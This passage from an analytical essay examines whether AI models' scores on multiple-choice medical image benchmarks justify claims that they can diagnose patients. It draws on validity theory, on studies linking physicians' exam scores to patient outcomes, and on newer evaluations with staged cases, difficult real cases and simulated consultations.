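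Bhowal and colleagues conclude that the stated reasoning strongly influences these models' decisions. The results support a narrower claim, that the answer usually agrees with the text before it. LLaVA-Med's explanations averaged eleven words, and one states only that the heart looks enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer, so editing it changes the answer the model has to repeat. The test also can't show why the model wrote the original sentence.

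Failure to follow an edit is ambiguous too. If someone changes "smooth" to "scaly" in the description of the rash, a model that checks the photograph again should keep its answer, as a careful doctor would, but it would then count as ignoring its own reasoning. Seeing the image did make the models somewhat less likely to follow the edited text. When the researchers supplied that text as outside evidence and replaced the image with plain grey, MedGemma changed its answer 12.4 points more often and LLaVA-Med 2.4 points more often.

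Editing the text is therefore more informative when the evaluator also edits the image. Suppose an evaluator changes only the edge of the rash in the photograph, from smooth to scaly, and runs the model many times on each version. If the description changes to "scaly" and the answer moves from B to C, both depend on that feature. If the answer moves but the description remains "smooth", the model is using something in the image that its explanation omits or gets wrong. If the description changes but the answer stays at B, the reason the model gave for B probably didn't determine its answer.

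The evaluator can also make the model answer before it writes anything. If the model chooses B just as often, it didn't need the written description to reach the answer, though it may still have needed the photograph.

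## From a test score to a claim about diagnosing patients

Suppose a model picks the right letter on 80% of a set of clinical images, and a hospital wants to know whether it can diagnose patients. Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out every step between a score and the claim someone bases on it, then checking the weakest steps hardest. Here the argument has four premises:

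1. The software records the letters correctly and compares them with correct keys.
2. A correct letter reflects the ability to read a clinical image and reason from it to a diagnosis.
3. The items stand for other items of their kind.
4. Success on such items carries over to patients.

Therefore, the model can diagnose patients from images.

Kane calls the first step scoring, the third generalization and the fourth extrapolation. The conclusion needs all four steps, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another.

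The first premise mostly holds, though some question sets have errors in their answer keys. The second is weaker, because models can exploit clues in the wording, keep much of their accuracy without the image, and sometimes justify a correct letter with a false description. Even if a model earned every mark by reading the image, the claim that it can diagnose patients would still depend on the last two premises.

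### Other items of the same kind

Chance variation is a small problem for the third premise. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on 743 items from the NEJM Image Challenge, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. On another 743 items of exactly the same kind, it would probably score within four points of 80.9%, provided it hadn't memorised the first set.

The standard error doesn't cover the variation in scores between different kinds of question, which can be large. GPT-5 scored almost 15 points lower on the NEJM items that need the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the Japanese licensing examinations differed by about 30 points between two professions.

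Items also differ from ordinary cases because of how people choose them. A journal editor wants a case that teaches readers something, which favours striking pictures and uncommon diseases. Someone has already picked the one photograph, or the one slice out of hundreds in a CT scan, that shows the finding. The case also needs an agreed answer, so patients whose doctors never settled on a diagnosis can't become items.

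This selection can push a score in either direction. Rare diseases make a quiz harder than a morning in a clinic, while clear pictures and settled diagnoses make it easier. If w is the share of each type of case in practice and a is the model's accuracy on that type, then

expected accuracy in practice = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A model that recognises 90% of typical rashes and 50% of atypical ones would score 82% on a quiz in which four fifths of the rashes are typical, but 70% in a clinic where half of them are. An evaluator who knows these proportions can correct for the difference. The evaluator can't correct for a type of case that the quiz leaves out, because the model's accuracy on it is unknown.

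### What a patient adds to an item

The hiker with the ring-shaped rash might see a doctor about tiredness and never mention the rash, which is behind one knee. The doctor would then have to do most of the diagnostic work before reaching the step that the item tests.

| Task in practice | What the rash item provides instead |
|---|---|
| Searching all the skin, or a whole scan | One photograph centred on the rash |
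| Noticing that nothing is wrong | A photograph that always shows a disease |
| Asking about travel, ticks and fever | The hiker's story, or no history at all |
| Ordering tests and judging the results | No tests to order |
| Keeping several diagnoses open while the illness develops | Five options and one answer, given immediately |
| Saying "I don't know" and referring the patient | No mark for doing so |

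Doctors also need judgement to interpret test results. Blood tests for Lyme disease are often negative in the first weeks of infection, so a doctor who trusts a negative result may leave an infected patient untreated.

Normal and unrelated images matter because they are so common. Consider a hypothetical model that names erythema migrans in 90% of the photographs that show it and in 5% of photographs of other rashes. If half of the photographs in a test show erythema migrans, about 95% of the model's erythema migrans diagnoses are correct. In a clinic where only 2 in 100 rashes are erythema migrans, the same model averages 1.8 correct diagnoses and 4.9 false alarms per 100 rashes, so only 27% of its erythema migrans diagnoses are correct. False alarms are a concern because leading models often reported lesions that software had erased.

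### The case for the multiple-choice format

A defender of the format can reply that no examination reproduces a clinic, and that multiple-choice questions cover many more cases in the same time. At 83 seconds per question, the average in the trial by Mee and colleagues, students can answer about 170 questions in four hours, which is enough time for only 16 consultations of 15 minutes. If an examinee succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 170 questions and 10 with 16 consultations. A test also needs to cover many conditions because a doctor who handles a heart attack well may still miss Lyme disease.

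Marking is also consistent and takes little work. A program can score hundreds of thousands of replies, whereas the ClinEdge study described below needed a surgeon and a panel of nineteen physicians to score 224.

The best evidence for the multiple-choice format comes from patient outcomes. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. The 2,525 attending doctors had all trained outside the United States and taken the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing examination. After adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each standard deviation increase in score (about 20 points) was associated with a 4% lower risk of death in hospital.

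Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 stays by Medicare patients and compared doctors within the same hospital. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% interval 3.1–13.0%), and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted in that time. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference is roughly one death per 360 stays.

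Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that training programmes had given the doctors, and these predicted none of the outcomes. The written examination was therefore a better predictor of patients' survival than the judgement of the people who trained the doctors at work.

Higher test scores were also associated with lower patient mortality in two later studies. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150,907 patients of 1,744 Pennsylvania doctors and found 6% lower odds of death in hospital for each standard deviation increase in licensing scores (interval 1–11%). *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death* (American Board of Internal Medicine, 2025) reports an 8% lower seven-day risk of death for patients of practising internists who scored in the top quarter on the board's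 continuing assessment. The organisations behind both tests have an interest in these results. The American Board of Internal Medicine was reporting on its own assessment, and Abulela and colleagues did their research within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the licensing examination.

The effects are modest, and none of the studies is an experiment, so they can't establish that the tested knowledge saved the patients. Abulela and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the variation in mortality to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. Mortality depends mostly on how ill the patient is, so what an examination measures can hardly have a large effect on it. The studies still give the fourth premise real support when it is applied to people.

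### Does the link with outcomes hold for AI models?

These studies estimate a slope. In simplified form,

outcome = a + b × score

where b is the improvement that goes with a higher score among licensed doctors. The starting level, a, reflects what those doctors share, including years of supervised work with patients and the ability to examine someone. A model hasn't had that preparation, so its starting level is unknown. A score of 95% can't reveal it, however steep the slope is for doctors.

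The slope may also differ between doctors and models. Doctors with high scores are probably also diligent and careful readers of patients' notes, and both traits help patients. A model can raise its score by training on half a million old questions without gaining either trait. It can also answer a question about a missing X-ray as though it had seen one. A doctor would be very unlikely to make this error, and an ordinary examination can't detect it. The examinations in these studies are mainly text, so the evidence is indirect even for doctors who read images.

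The argument requires a comparable study of models. The nearest thing to one is NOHARM, a benchmark based on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, the safety of 31 models' recommendations correlated only moderately with their results on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks. The potential for severe harm arose in up to 22.2% of cases. Benchmark scores therefore give some information about safety, but not enough to replace a safety test.

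Gu and colleagues found that newer models, which do better on ordinary items, also do better on harder tests. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o both on items that need the image and on items with swapped images, although the second difference could be due to chance. This makes it implausible that the newer models' gains come only from clues and memory. But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so this pattern is little help in judging which of two models from the same year would be safer with patients.

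How models compare with physicians can depend on the type of question, even within one examination. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares models with two physicians on questions about prenatal diagnosis. The models did as well as both physicians or better on factual questions and matching questions, but even the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 points on questions built around a patient's case. This gap comes from a comparison with one expert, and a different chief physician might have scored lower.

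### Cases that unfold in stages

Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on several of the tasks that a single item leaves out (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, April 2026). They used 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The cases are mostly text, with some X-rays, scans and heart tracings. Each case begins with the history and examination, and the model has to say which diagnoses are still possible. It then answers questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The model receives the correct information for each new stage even if it failed the previous one.

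Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that conducted the study, summarized it in a press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. It reported that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

The second figure depends heavily on how the replies were marked. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains that these questions ask which of several conditions the examinee can't yet rule out. The model therefore doesn't have to think of the diagnoses unaided. A medical student matched each model's reply to the listed options, and the reply failed unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one.

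Suppose the list for the rash has eight conditions, four of which remain possible. A model that names those four and adds eczema fails, as does a model that names only Lyme disease. With partial credit, the first model would score seven out of eight, because it classified seven of the conditions correctly.

Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports that the models were about 75% accurate on these questions with partial credit. If a model judges each condition correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every condition right on only 18% of six-condition lists (0.75⁶) and 10% of eight-condition lists. A model can therefore fail on more than 80% of whole lists while judging individual conditions fairly well.

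The two headline figures, a success rate above 90% on final diagnoses and a failure rate of 80% on lists of possible diagnoses, probably use different scoring rules. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* gives strict failure rates for final diagnoses only as below 40%, which would be an odd way to describe a success rate above 90%. The statistical model that Rao and colleagues fitted to question-level accuracy offers a fairer comparison, with final diagnoses scoring about 21 points higher than lists of possible diagnoses. That is still a substantial weakness, but a much smaller one than the headline figures imply.

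Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep considering several possibilities. The failure rate can't show this, because a model that keeps too many diagnoses open also fails. Counting omitted and added conditions separately would show which error the models make. No clinicians answered the questions, so nobody knows how often a good doctor would match the answer key exactly. The researchers also left optional reasoning modes and web search off, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

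Their summary score, PrIME-LLM, needs similar care. It plots accuracy on the five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by that of a perfect one:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

If all five accuracies equal a, the PrIME-LLM score is a². The models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring, since 0.81 and 0.90 squared are 0.66 and 0.81. Rao and colleagues present the wider range as a sign that the new score shows differences that are not visible in accuracy, but the two measures rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

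### Thirty-two difficult cases from real patients

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) reported much worse results on cases from clinical practice. They gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 cases, nearly all with the patient's own X-rays or scans. The answer key was each patient's documented course, such as what surgeons found when they operated. Eleven cases had answer options and 21 did not. An orthopaedic surgeon graded every response, and nineteen physicians then reviewed the grades.

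Of the 224 responses, 47 (21%) passed. The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases.

Some of the failures involve tasks from the table above. One X-ray showed two fractures, and only two systems found both. Another X-ray came from a 73-year-old woman who had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two systems recommended replacing the joint again, which the graders considered unnecessary. On the cases the systems failed, none of their answers expressed uncertainty or included a request for a better image.

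ClinEdge also marked multiple-choice answers more strictly than exact matching does. To pass, a system had to choose the right option and read the image correctly. In one case, the team paired the image with a misleading history. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed because they misread the image.

The 21% isn't an estimate of how often these systems fail in ordinary practice, and Sharma and colleagues say so. They included a case only if it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. Several of the wrong options were answers AI systems had already given to the open-ended versions, which makes systems unusually likely to choose them. No doctors took the test, so no score supports the remark that a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material.

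The sample also has only 26 distinct scenarios, because six patients appear twice, once with options and once without. The seven systems tend to fail on the same cases, so their 224 responses aren't independent. The published 95% interval of 16–27% doesn't account for this. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, against 66.8% expected by chance. Adjusting for this overlap makes the 224 responses equivalent to roughly 95 independent ones and widens the interval to about 14–30%. The wider interval still applies only to cases chosen in the same way, mostly in orthopaedics.

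For the six patients who appear twice, 16 of 42 verdicts (38%) differed between the two formats, ten in favour of the open-ended version and six in favour of the options. Sharma and colleagues call this a real effect of format because the interval around 38% excludes zero, but some verdicts would have changed even if the format had stayed the same. Each system answered each version only once, and the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates.

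The study supports the narrower claim that in some real cases, several leading systems misread the image, agree on a wrong plan and express no doubt. A high average score on exam questions doesn't rule out such failures. The grading has limits too, since the lead surgeon also chose the cases and wrote the options, and the physicians on the panel reviewed existing grades instead of grading from scratch.

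### Consultations and hospital records

Results from simulated consultations are much more favourable to AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists recent comparisons with doctors, including these:

| Task | AI model | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chats with patient actors (2025) | PaLM 2, specially trained | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 66% | 78% |
| Chats with patient actors, including skin photographs, heart tracings and documents (2026) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
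| Care over several visits by patient actors (2026) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, specially trained | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Second opinions on real emergency cases (2026) | o1 | Exact or nearly correct diagnosis at triage | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Simulated emergency department using past hospital records (2026) | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Correct diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The second row is the most relevant to images. The model had to conduct the conversation and interpret what the patient sent without a list of answers, and it still outscored 19 primary care physicians. In the simulated emergency department, the AI requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. Much newer models now exist and may do better.

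In the emergency cases, the model's advantage over two physicians was greatest at triage, where they scored 50.0% and 55.3%, reports epocrates, a medical reference service. This is some evidence against the idea that models are weakest when information is scarce. But there were only 76 cases, and the model led the higher-scoring physician by about nine, which could be chance. The comparison also used only text, so it doesn't show that the model can read a scan.

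Microsoft's MAI-DxO chooses which tests to order, another task missing from multiple-choice questions. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed simulation in which the system was more accurate than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) puts the system's accuracy on complex cases at 83%.

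All this is better evidence about diagnosis than a letter score, but it supports claims only about the systems tested, in the setting used. It doesn't show that another model with the same examination score could do as well. The simulations also favour the AI in some respects. Doctors had to consult by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and couldn't examine patients. The simulated emergency department generated its patients' replies from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out what matters.

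Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified the medical problem 95% of the time when they received the scenario directly, but less than 35% of the time when people presented the same kind of scenario in conversation. The chatbots' medical knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the drop came from the exchange between the person and the chatbot.

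An opinion article in BMJ Future Health (2026) suggests that AI-simulated patients are easier to diagnose than real ones because real patients don't know which details are relevant, so they may leave out important symptoms and include distracting details. The long stem of the rash item avoids this problem because its writer knew the answer and chose to mention Connecticut, June and the two-week delay.

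A diagnosis alone doesn't establish how urgently a patient needs care. In a study described in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated the seriousness of 52% of emergency cases. One was a hypothetical patient with diabetic ketoacidosis whose breathing was about to fail, and ChatGPT didn't direct the patient to the emergency department.
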